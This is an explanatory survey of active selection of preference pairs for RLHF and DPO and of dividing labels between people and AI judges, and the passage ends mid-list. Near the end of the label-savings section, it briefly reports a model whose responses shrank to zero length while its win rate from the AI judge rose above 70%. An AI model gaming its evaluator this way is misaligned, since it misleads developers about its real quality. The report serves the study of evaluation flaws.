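Suppose each member of an ensemble of reward models estimates the probability p that a labeler will prefer the first response in a pair, and let p̄ be the average estimate. The entropy

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

measures how unpredictable a label is. It peaks at p = 50%, where it equals 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Three acquisition rules pick the pair with the highest value of

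- entropy: h(p̄)
- variance: the average of (p − p̄)² across the members
- expected information gain: h(p̄) minus the average of h(p) across the members.

In the last formula, h(p̄) is the total unpredictability of the label, and the average of h(p) is the unpredictability that would remain if the developer knew which member was right. The difference is how much the developer can expect to learn from the label about which member is right. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) builds on this rule. The variance rule in Asghari and colleagues' system compares all 120 possible pairs among 16 responses.

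The table compares the rules on four invented pairs. The near-tie score in the last column comes from a rule explained below.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Entropy | Variance | Information gain | Near-tie score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | half 90%, half 10% | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 2.2 |
| 3 | half 98%, half 60% | 0.51 | 0.036 | 0.13 | −0.4 |
| 4 | half 60%, half 40% | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

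Entropy ranks Pairs 1 and 2 equally, although a label on Pair 1 would give no information about which ensemble member is right. A single label on Pair 2 would change the odds between the two halves of the ensemble from even to 9 to 1. Variance and information gain both rank Pair 2 higher. Like any ensemble method, they cannot detect an error that every member shares.

### Finding the best response

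Variance and information gain do not measure how good the responses are. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that choosing comparisons by such criteria can use labels on responses that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor.

In the slow program example, suppose the model also writes two broken programs, D and E, each with an estimated reward of −5 and a range of −8 to −2. Neither can be as good as Response A, whose reward is at least 1.8. But the probability that a labeler prefers D to E could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.8%, a wider range than for any other pair. A rule that picks the pair with the widest range therefore sends D and E to the labeler. The labeler's answer may improve the reward model's scores for broken programs, but it probably won't help the model choose between A, B and C.

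Double Thompson sampling avoids this. It draws one ensemble member at random and takes the response that this member scores highest. To find the second response, it keeps drawing members until one scores a different response highest. If none does after a set number of tries, it picks the second response at random. A response's chance of being chosen therefore depends on how likely it is to be the best, according to the ensemble. This rule did better than the variance rule in Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulations.

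Melikidze and colleagues compare several such rules. In the table, P_low and P_high are the lower and upper ends of the range for the probability that a labeler prefers y to y′.

| Rule | How it picks a pair | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Infomax | largest P_high − P_low | D and E |
| Double Thompson sampling | favorites of two random ensemble members | two of A, B and C |
| MaxMinLCB | the response with the best worst-case P_low, and the opponent that gives it that worst case | A and C |
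| DeltaUCB | largest P_high | C with D or E |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | one random member's favorite and another's least favorite | A, B or C with D or E |

The last two rules are meant to select pairs that differ greatly in quality. A labeler will almost certainly prefer C to a broken program, so the label provides little information about the reward. The pair may still be good training data, for the same reason that Olmo 3's developers paired a large model's responses with a small one's. The best rule therefore depends partly on whether the labels will be used to train a reward model or used directly in DPO.

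### Choosing unfamiliar pairs

Rules from optimal experimental design measure how much a pair differs from the pairs already labeled. As in DEPO's bonus, the measure comes from the confidence ellipsoid's matrix H and the difference ψ between the two responses' embeddings:

u = √(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ).

G-optimal design distributes the labels to minimize the largest u among all pairs. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of H, which minimizes the ellipsoid's volume.

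*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) weights each pair in H by p(1 − p), because a predictable label carries less information. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)u², so a greedy D-optimal rule picks the pair with the largest p(1 − p)u². If two pairs are equally unfamiliar, one with a 50% prediction scores about five times as high as one with a 95% prediction. When u is small, this score is about twice the expected information gain, so ranking pairs by either one gives nearly the same order. According to the paper, a design without these weights is not guaranteed to be optimal.

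### When a near-tie is still worth asking about

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a rule should consider where a pair's error range lies as well as how wide it is. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest

b · u − |r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)|,

where b · u is the half-width of the range for the reward gap, and r̂ is the estimated reward. The score is positive only while the range includes zero, meaning that either response could still be the better one.

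In the table of four pairs, the reward gap for Pair 3 lies between 0.4 and 3.9. The first response is better across that range, so another label would only refine the estimate of how much better it is. Pair 4's range is much narrower, from −0.4 to 0.4, but it includes zero, so the near-tie rule ranks Pair 4 above Pair 3. Variance and information gain both rank Pair 3 higher. Pair 1 is the closest tie but scores zero because all ensemble members already predict a tie.

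Zhao and Jun give an example in which the difference is large. It has d pairs, each depending on its own feature. One pair has a reward gap of ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based only on width keeps choosing all the pairs about equally often until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The near-tie rule stops choosing each easy pair once that pair's range excludes zero, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

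They prove a general guarantee for a more complicated algorithm. The main term in its label count is

ρ* = the smallest possible value, over all ways of dividing the labels, of the largest ψᵀH⁻¹ψ / (reward gap)² among the pairs.

Here H is the weighted matrix for one label's worth of data. Zhao and Jun also prove that, if the reward gaps are not too large, no reliable method can improve on this term by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But the guarantee has other terms, and in the example with d = 100, the warm-up alone takes more than 200 million labels. The algorithm also has to collect new labels for all its chosen pairs at the end, because its confidence bound does not hold when earlier labels influenced which pairs it chose.

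Picking the pair with the smallest estimated gap can fail badly. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, 40 of 100 pairs had small gaps and nearly the same features. The rule used its labels on these pairs, which gave little information about other directions in feature space, so the ranges for many easy pairs stayed wide. It did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

Labeling a near-tie may not be worthwhile even when its order is uncertain. If the true gap is 0.1, labelers prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 labels on that pair alone to distinguish this from an even split, compared with about 18 for a gap of 1. Choosing the worse response loses only 0.1 points. If people are evenly divided over a pair, no number of labels will identify a winner. Zhao and Jun exclude this case from their theory by assuming that every gap is larger than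 zero.

### Choosing prompts and filling a batch

Dwaracherla et al., Asghari et al. and Melikidze et al. all choose a pair of responses for each prompt but do not choose the prompts. For a prompt to classify a comment's sentiment, the variance rule in Asghari et al.'s system selected the answers "positive" and "Neutral.", which is a useful comparison. If all 16 answers had been "positive", the system would still have sent two of them to a labeler. Asghari et al. leave the choice of prompts to future work.

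The algorithm in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) chooses both the prompt and the pair of responses. It finds the pair with the largest u for each prompt, then picks the prompt whose pair has the largest u overall.

When labels arrive in large batches, a system that chooses prompts can fill a batch with near-copies of the same prompt. Suppose 50 prompts are near-copies of one another, each with a pair whose u is 1, and many unrelated prompts have pairs with a u of 0.6. If the scores stay fixed within a batch of 50, the system picks all the near-copies. It can avoid this by updating H after each pick, which requires the pair's embeddings but not its label. If H starts as the identity matrix, u for the remaining copies falls to 0.71 after one pick and 0.58 after two, so the third pick is an unrelated prompt. Das and colleagues'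 practical version, however, keeps the scores fixed within a batch.

Melo and colleagues solve the same problem by adding a diversity term to the information gain. The term is larger for prompts in sparse regions of the embedding space and shrinks as similar prompts are added to the batch. They suggest that Gleave and Irving found no benefit from active selection in 2022 because the batches were redundant and the uncertainty estimates were poor.

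### How random prompts can waste labels

Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error, using a problem with N prompts and two responses to each. For every prompt, one response has a reward α/2 higher than the other. The better response's embedding minus the other's is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, for which it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true reward weight vector is α · (1/2, √3/2), and the learner knows that its length is at most α.

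Suppose there are 10,000 prompts and the developer labels 100 random ones. The proof sets α to about 18.4, so labelers almost always choose the better response. With at least 98% probability, the sample misses the unusual prompt and every label favors the better response. The best fit then puts all the weight on the first feature. It predicts that the better response to the unusual prompt is 9.2 points worse than the other response, when it is actually 9.2 points better.

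If labelers always get the comparison with the largest u, they will label the unusual prompt by the second round. One label for each kind of prompt is enough to recover the true weights exactly, provided both labels favor the better response.

This result matters mainly if rare prompts are important, because Das and colleagues measure the error on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is only about 0.001 points. They also prove that their algorithm's worst-prompt error shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. But the bound contains √κ, where κ is the inverse of the Bradley-Terry curve's smallest slope. In this example κ is about 100 million, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds about 100 million, even though two labels can be enough.

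### Active selection for DPO

Das and colleagues' method trains a linear reward model and then runs PPO. Active versions of DPO have to get their scores from the policy.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, choose prompts and pairs in separate steps.

1. Draw a large random set of prompts, and estimate the entropy of the model's responses to each by sampling several and averaging −log π(y | x).
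2. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy and generate a pair of responses for each.
3. Label the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, |r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)|.
4. Retrain the original model with DPO on all the labels so far.

The entropy here measures how varied the model's responses are, not how uncertain people's preferences are. It also adds up over tokens, so prompts that call for long answers tend to rank higher.

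Step 3 is the opposite of the near-tie rule. Muldrew and colleagues use it because DPO's update is large when the implicit reward is confidently wrong. A pair with a gap of 3 gets a weight of 0.95 in the gradient if the implicit reward ranks it incorrectly and 0.05 if it ranks it correctly. A tie gets 0.5 either way. So large-gap pairs get more weight than ties on average only if the implicit reward misranks more than half of them. Muldrew and colleagues argue that errors are common early in training. The rule might also help by selecting pairs with a clear contrast, as DeltaUCB does. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a similar two-step rule against random selection with the same number of labels.

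Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO), from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), instead requests labels for pairs with a small gap in implicit reward. In the main experiment, the gap must be below 1.5, which means the model gives the response it favors less than an 82% chance of being preferred. (The published formula has the inequality reversed, but the text and results match this description.) For other pairs, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. This saves labels but reinforces any confident mistake, because training on the prediction widens the gap.

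Neither method can distinguish Pair 1 from Pair 2, because each uses a single implicit reward, and the gap in that reward is about zero for both pairs. ADPO would send both pairs to labelers, while Muldrew and colleagues' rule would send neither.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, measure unfamiliarity instead. They compute the gradient of each response's implicit reward with respect to the model's weights, which shows how training on that response would change the model. Let g be the difference between the two responses' gradients and V the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. Their method picks the pair with the largest

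√(gᵀV⁻¹g).

The score uses the confidence ellipsoid with gradients in place of embeddings, so it changes as the policy changes. The method also updates V after each pick within a batch.

Gradients for a whole language model are too large to store for every response, so Lin and colleagues compute them only for low-rank adapters, then compress them with a random projection to a size such as 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same length, because longer responses have smaller gradients and the selection rule would otherwise favor short ones. Their error bound holds for very wide, fully connected networks. They argue that it extends to transformers, but the compression and scaling move the method further from the setting the bound covers.

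### How a query differs from an optimistic bonus

An optimistic bonus changes what the policy writes by favoring responses that might have a high reward. An acquisition rule instead selects which of the policy's existing responses to compare, and a comparison can be informative even if both responses are bad, as with D and E.

A good acquisition rule therefore can't replace exploration, since it can only select from responses that have been sampled. In the two-response problem where online DPO fails, the reference policy writes the better response about once in 268,000 samples. An acquisition rule might well select that response when it appears, but if the system samples 16 responses per prompt, it appears for only about one prompt in 17,000.

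An algorithm can explore and choose which pairs to label in separate steps. The one in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses randomized exploration to collect a batch of candidate pairs without asking for labels, then uses D-optimal design to choose which to label.

Ji and colleagues combine optimism with a decision about whether to ask a labeler. For each prompt, their theoretical algorithm draws a random opponent and finds the response with the highest upper bound on its lead over that opponent. If u for this pair is below a threshold, the algorithm uses the response without asking a labeler. Otherwise, it samples a response from the current policy and asks a labeler to compare it with the opponent.

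Let Δ be the smallest gap in reward between the best response to any prompt and a worse one. If the threshold is low enough, the remaining error is smaller than Δ, so the response with the highest upper bound is the best one and a label would not change the choice. Ji and colleagues prove that the total number of queries grows as d²/Δ², however many prompts the system handles. With d = 100 and Δ = 0.1, that is about a million queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The developer has to know Δ to set the threshold. For a language model, Δ is probably close to zero, since a good answer usually has many wordings that are almost as good, which would make the bound too large to be useful. The theory does not cover ADPO, which replaces u with the gap in implicit reward.

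## How many labels active selection saves

Estimates range from no saving to a tenfold reduction in the number of labels needed. The tenfold results come from simulations in which a reward model replaces human labelers. On recorded human labels, active selection has saved between none and about two thirds of the labels. Part of the largest saving comes from training online, which a developer can do without active selection.

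### A tenfold saving with simulated labelers

The system built by Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, the simulator scored both and chose one at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability. The same simulator then estimated how often each trained model would beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

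The experiment compared four methods.

| Method | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent for labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model | two random samples |
| Periodic | a new model after every 25,600 labels | two random samples |
| Online | a new model after every 64 labels | a random 2 of 16 samples |
| Information-directed | a new model after every 64 labels | the 2 of 16 with the highest variance |

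The last two methods differ almost entirely in how they choose the pair. The information-directed method also has a more complex reward model, but Asghari and colleagues found that a more complex output layer did not help the other methods. They conclude that online training and the choice of pairs each bring large gains. But they report a label saving only for the whole information-directed system compared with the offline one, so the tenfold figure is not the saving from active selection alone.

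The gap between the offline and online methods also has several causes. The online method updates the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline method uses random pairs. The online method also includes a correction that prevents collapse. Comparing them with the periodic method at 20,000 labels can't separate these effects, because the periodic method's first 25,600 labels are all on the starting model's responses.

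A developer who already trains iteratively should therefore expect to save less than 90% of the labels. The schedule is also hard to follow with human labelers, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, while Lambert describes a typical purchase of human data as arriving in about six deliveries. Asghari and colleagues also chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

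### The affirmative nudge

Online RLHF often improves for a while and then collapses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant, ε, to the policy update. For each pair, the system updates the policy on both responses, and the update for response y against y′ is

(p(y ≻ y′ | x) − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(y | x),

minus a KL penalty. Here p is the reward model's predicted probability that y wins, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the policy's weights must move to make y more likely.

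Suppose p = 0.7. Without the nudge, the better response gets a weight of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With ε = 0.05, the weights become +0.25 and −0.15. A plausible reason this helps is that lowering a response's probability can move probability to text the model never sampled, as in DPO. The nudge works against this by adding a little supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses.

Lowering the learning rate and keeping a version of the model from before the collapse were simpler ways to avoid it, but both gave worse final performance. Updating the policy directly from labels, without a reward model, did only somewhat better than offline RLHF.

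This system also uses an unusual KL penalty, which pulls the policy toward a moving average of its own recent weights instead of a fixed reference policy. The policy can therefore drift far from where it started if the reward model keeps rewarding changes in the same direction.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would let their method match offline RLHF with a billion. They did not test this. They fitted each method's win rate after n labels to the curve

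w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b),

with separate constants a and b for each method, and extended the curves. The offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond 200,000 labels.

The result depends heavily on the fitted exponents. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at one million imply that the number of offline labels needed grows roughly as n^2.2, where n is the number of labels the new method uses. If it grew as n^1.5 instead, the saving at one million labels would be about 70-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison, so it ignores any limit set by model size or flaws in the reward model.

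### An earlier tenfold result

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a tenfold saving in 2024, in a simpler experiment. They left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged and trained only a reward model, which picked the best of 100 responses to each prompt. With double Thompson sampling, about 3,000 simulated labels gave the same win rate as 30,000 labels on randomly sampled pairs. The best selection rule without uncertainty estimates needed far more labels than double Thompson sampling, so the estimates contributed to the saving.

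Each update used only the most recent 3,200 labels. This design choice limits how much a method can gain from a large number of ordinary labels, so it may have increased the gap.

The variance rule did well early in this experiment but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Yet the 2026 system used the variance rule to get its result. The rule may work better there because the system's language model keeps improving, so fewer of its 16 candidates are bad responses that would waste a label.

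### Choosing among responses from 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues tested selection rules on a much more varied pool. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote a response, and each rule picked two of them. An AI judge scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average score became the preferred response. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each rule's dataset.

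The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The first column of gains is the average across four benchmarks, and the second is the gain in accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the first and 2 points in the second as noise.

| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO model | Reward model |
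|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, the two rules that select for a large difference in quality produced better DPO models than random selection did with 60,000, at least six times as many. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset.

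The three older rules produced worse DPO models than random selection did. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as intended, but often paired two strong ones, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. This is consistent with the 2024 result because Dwaracherla and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, a task that depends on telling strong responses apart.

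For DPO, the method with the best average uses no labels. It uses the same Qwen pairing as Olmo 3 and always treats the larger model's response as better. Much of active selection's gain here was therefore also available from knowing which model wrote each response. However, the label-free method did poorly for reward models and lost much of its advantage under two other training losses, IPO and SimPO.

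More than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's lead over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge grades the answers. The lead was 3.1 points on grade-school math and 2.2 on instruction following.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO. It tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which favors pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several judges. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, although many of the differences were small.

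Random selection won all six comparisons judged by a GPT-5 model. The table gives win rates over the starting model, with standard deviations across training runs.

| Task and model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 |
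| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 |

This is stronger evidence against one rule than against active selection in general. The rule uses no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Lin and colleagues also found it unreliable, since it did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that the rule helps early in training but later selects pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

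ActiveDPO, a selection rule from Lin and colleagues, produced higher average rewards than random selection on three models and two datasets. It picked 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs in each round. A public reward model both labeled the pairs and scored the results. Lin and colleagues do not convert the gain into a number of labels saved. They expect selection rules to perform more alike when labels are very noisy or models are larger.

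Active selection also takes more computing time. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time is a serious drawback if an AI judge answers almost instantly. It matters much less when people compare the pairs, since *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* assumes that one human comparison takes five minutes.

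### Why the results differ

A selection rule can help only if the candidates differ in how useful their labels would be. Thirty models of different sizes produce many pairs with a large difference in quality, while two samples from one fine-tuned model may be nearly interchangeable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes its result partly to samples from the current model already being informative, which makes a random pair good enough. But Asghari and colleagues also sampled from a single current model and still found a large benefit from choosing pairs. The difference in results could come from their trained uncertainty estimate, their more varied prompts, or their larger choice of 120 possible pairs per prompt.

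A developer can also enlarge the pool of candidate comparisons without generating more text. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. With two responses to each of 100 prompts, there are 100 pairs within prompts but 19,900 pairs in all. The researchers found that allowing these comparisons made labels considerably more efficient for training reward models. But labelers must then judge, for example, whether a poem answers its prompt better than a program answers a different one, and people may find such judgments harder to make consistently.

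Shen and colleagues also compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The weighted D-optimal rule, which favors unfamiliar pairs with a moderate reward gap, gave strong and stable results. But Melikidze and colleagues got their best reward model from pairs with very unequal rewards, so there is no settled advice on how large the gap should be.

Active selection may help less when the base model is already strong. *Random Is Hard to Beat* argues that preference training mostly adjusts the style of such a model, and that a random sample of pairs can teach this style. None of these experiments trained a policy with more than 9 billion parameters, so the evidence on model size is limited. But Melo and colleagues tested reward models built on frozen language models with 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. Their method saved between 31% and 33% of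 the labels at every size, so the benefit does not necessarily disappear with larger models.

Active selection also saves fewer labels when a batch contains near-copies. When Melo and colleagues selected by expected information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Repeats were likely because their dataset has about 93,000 comparisons on only 14,000 prompts. Asghari and colleagues used each prompt once, so their batches could not contain several pairs for the same prompt.

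The evaluation can also change the apparent saving. Most of these studies use the same judge to label the training pairs and to score the trained model, so a method gets credit for learning the judge's errors faster. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports a run in which the average length of Gemma-2B's responses to a sample of 16 prompts fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%.

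On harmlessness tasks with weak judges, active selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B from such failures. With one judge, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9, and hardly changed under active selection. A single collapse among three runs would produce figures like these. On UltraFeedback, a Llama model showed the opposite pattern, losing 9.4 points under active selection and gaining slightly under random selection. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that active selection makes training more stable.

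### What changes with human labels

In the tests with real human labels, researchers hide the labels in an existing dataset and reveal only those that the selection rule picks. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* reports such a test on Reddit summaries, in which entropy, variance and Thompson sampling all failed to beat random selection. The reward model had 417 million parameters and received 4,096 labels, each for the comparison that the rule scored highest among 16 drawn at random.

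Poor uncertainty estimates probably contributed. When Gleave and Irving used simulated labels instead of human ones, so that they knew the true probabilities, the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was at most 0.36. Redundant batches contributed less than Melo and colleagues suggest, because choosing one comparison from every 16 random ones limits how many near-duplicates a selection rule can pick.

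Melo and colleagues later used the same human labels with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Selecting by information gain alone still did no better than random selection on Reddit summaries. Adding the term that favors diverse prompts saved 33% of the labels. The saving was 68% when they tested the reward model on news summaries, which were not in its training data. These figures are based on how well the reward model predicts human choices, and they did not train a policy with it.

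Even saving a third of the labels is valuable. At five minutes per comparison, 100,000 labels take about four years of full-time work, so needing a third fewer would save about 16 months.

A test outside language models also found that the benefit of active selection disappeared with human labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes an active method for simulated control tasks and tests it mainly with synthetic labels from a single source. With crowd-sourced human labels, no active method beat the same method with randomly selected queries. But no method predicted those labels well, so they may have been too inconsistent for any selection rule to help.

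Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator gave the same answer twice to the same question only 62% of the time on average, below the 72% agreement among labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, so simulated labels are not simply cleaner than human ones. But the simulator's noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which the learner also assumes. Human labels can depart from that formula, and people can share errors that a selection rule might run into more often than random selection would. The simulator also matched recorded human choices only about 75% of the time, partly because those choices are noisy themselves.

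None of these tests sent newly written pairs to people during training. Gleave and Irving note that a fixed dataset may understate the benefit of active selection, because a system that writes new responses could create more informative pairs than the dataset contains. In the simulations, the system can write new responses, so the larger savings there may come partly from more informative pairs and not only from easier labels.

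## How labels are divided between people and AI judges

Active selection reduces the number of comparisons that need a label. A developer can also save money by having an AI judge label most comparisons and sending only some to people. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an AI label often costs 10 to 100 times less than a human one. Human labels help most on comparisons that the judge gets wrong, but the developer doesn't know in advance which those are and has to guess when choosing which comparisons to send to people.

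### A threshold on the judge's confidence

The simplest rule is to keep the AI judge's label if the judge's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise ask a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold in three steps.

1. Collect human labels on about 500 comparisons, and record the judge's choice and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 99.9%. Among the comparisons above it, count how often the judge disagrees with people, and compute an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that holds with 90% confidence.
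3. Lower the threshold gradually, and stop at the last value that keeps this limit below the target.

Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 comparisons above some threshold. The observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate would be 8%, but the upper limit would be about 11%, so the threshold would fail.

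When a judge's confidence in a comparison is below the threshold, Jung and colleagues' system sends the comparison to a stronger AI judge, and leaves it unlabeled if no judge is confident enough. A developer could send the unlabeled comparisons to people. On Reddit summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the judges labeled 56% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's labels whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of splits.

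A better confidence estimate lets the judge label more comparisons. Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and average the resulting probabilities. On one chatbot dataset, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from 22 points to 10.

### What a threshold misses

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 comparisons with the invented error rates below.

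| Stated confidence | Comparisons | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 8% | 40 |
| 85% | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| 75% | 150 | 30% | 45 |
| 55% | 100 | 45% | 45 |

The judge makes 180 errors. If people label the 10% of cases where the judge is least confident, and are always right, they correct 45 of them. A random 10% would contain only about 18 errors, so selecting cases by confidence corrects about 2.5 times as many. But 135 errors remain, more than the 100 implied by the judge's stated confidence.

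If people labeled the half of the comparisons on which the AI judge was least confident, 40 errors would still remain, all made with 95% confidence. A confidence threshold high enough to catch those errors would send all 1,000 comparisons to people.

People are also less reliable on the comparisons that AI judges decline than on those the judges accept. In one of Jung and colleagues' tests, human labelers agreed with the majority 82% of the time on declined comparisons and 90% on accepted ones. If people mislabeled 20 of the 100 comparisons in the example, 155 errors would remain instead of 135.

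The remaining errors do the most harm if they share a cause, such as a bias toward longer answers, because more data will not average them out.

### How often judges are confidently wrong

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs of responses, one correct and one subtly wrong. The table covers the pairs on which a judge stated a confidence of roughly 90% or more.

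| Judge | Share of all pairs | Error rate on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 46% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 89% | 80% |

The two most accurate judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, were this confident on 63% to 69% of pairs and wrong on 9% to 12% of those, close to the error rate their confidence implies. Ordinary preference data are easier to judge than JudgeBench, and newer judges are stronger, so a current pipeline should make fewer confident errors than most of these judges did.

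Asking an AI judge about the same pair repeatedly didn't give a more reliable confidence score than asking it to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 about each pair ten times and used the consistency of its answers as the score. This score differed from the model's accuracy by 35 points on average, compared with 26 for its stated confidence.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger test, found little benefit from routing by confidence. It compared 416 people with AI models on 3,957 safety-related questions with known answers. Groups of three people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect routing rule would have reached 78%. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, even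 the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher on a correct answer than on a wrong one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Routing questions to people looks better in studies that define the human label as correct, because each human answer then fixes any error the AI judge made on that question. In Shi and colleagues' test, replacing Sonnet's answer with the human one would have introduced an error on 15.5% of the questions.

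On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were also right less often when they saw its top three answers (21% of the time) than when they worked unaided (37%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the answers, but it is a reason to hide the judge's label from the people who check it.

### Predicting the benefit of a human label

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues send selected comparisons to people, use AI labels for the rest and train on both. Ding, Gao and colleagues follow this approach in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), and choose which comparisons people label by estimating how much each human label would help.

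Ding and colleagues measure the benefit by how wrong the AI label is likely to be. Let p be the AI's estimate of the probability that a person prefers the first response, and q the average estimate from several other models. The expected squared error of the AI label is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A comparison with a higher score is more likely to go to a person. If p is 95% and q is 30%, the score is 0.63, while a comparison that every model puts at 50% scores 0.25. A confident error can therefore go to a person if the other models disagree. If they also predict 95%, the score is only 0.05.

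The method also gives extra weight to comparisons from people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. In one setting, a comparison from someone whose preferences the AI predicts with an accuracy of 0.6 counts 2.7 times as much as one from someone at 0.8. Models trained with human labels on 20% of comparisons predicted preferences better than models trained only on AI labels, closing 75% to 86% of the gap to models trained only on human labels. The people in this test were simulated, so their preferences may be more regular than those of real people.

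### Finding labels that do not fit

Reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), sends people the AI labels that look most out of place.

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. For each pair, the system subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned.
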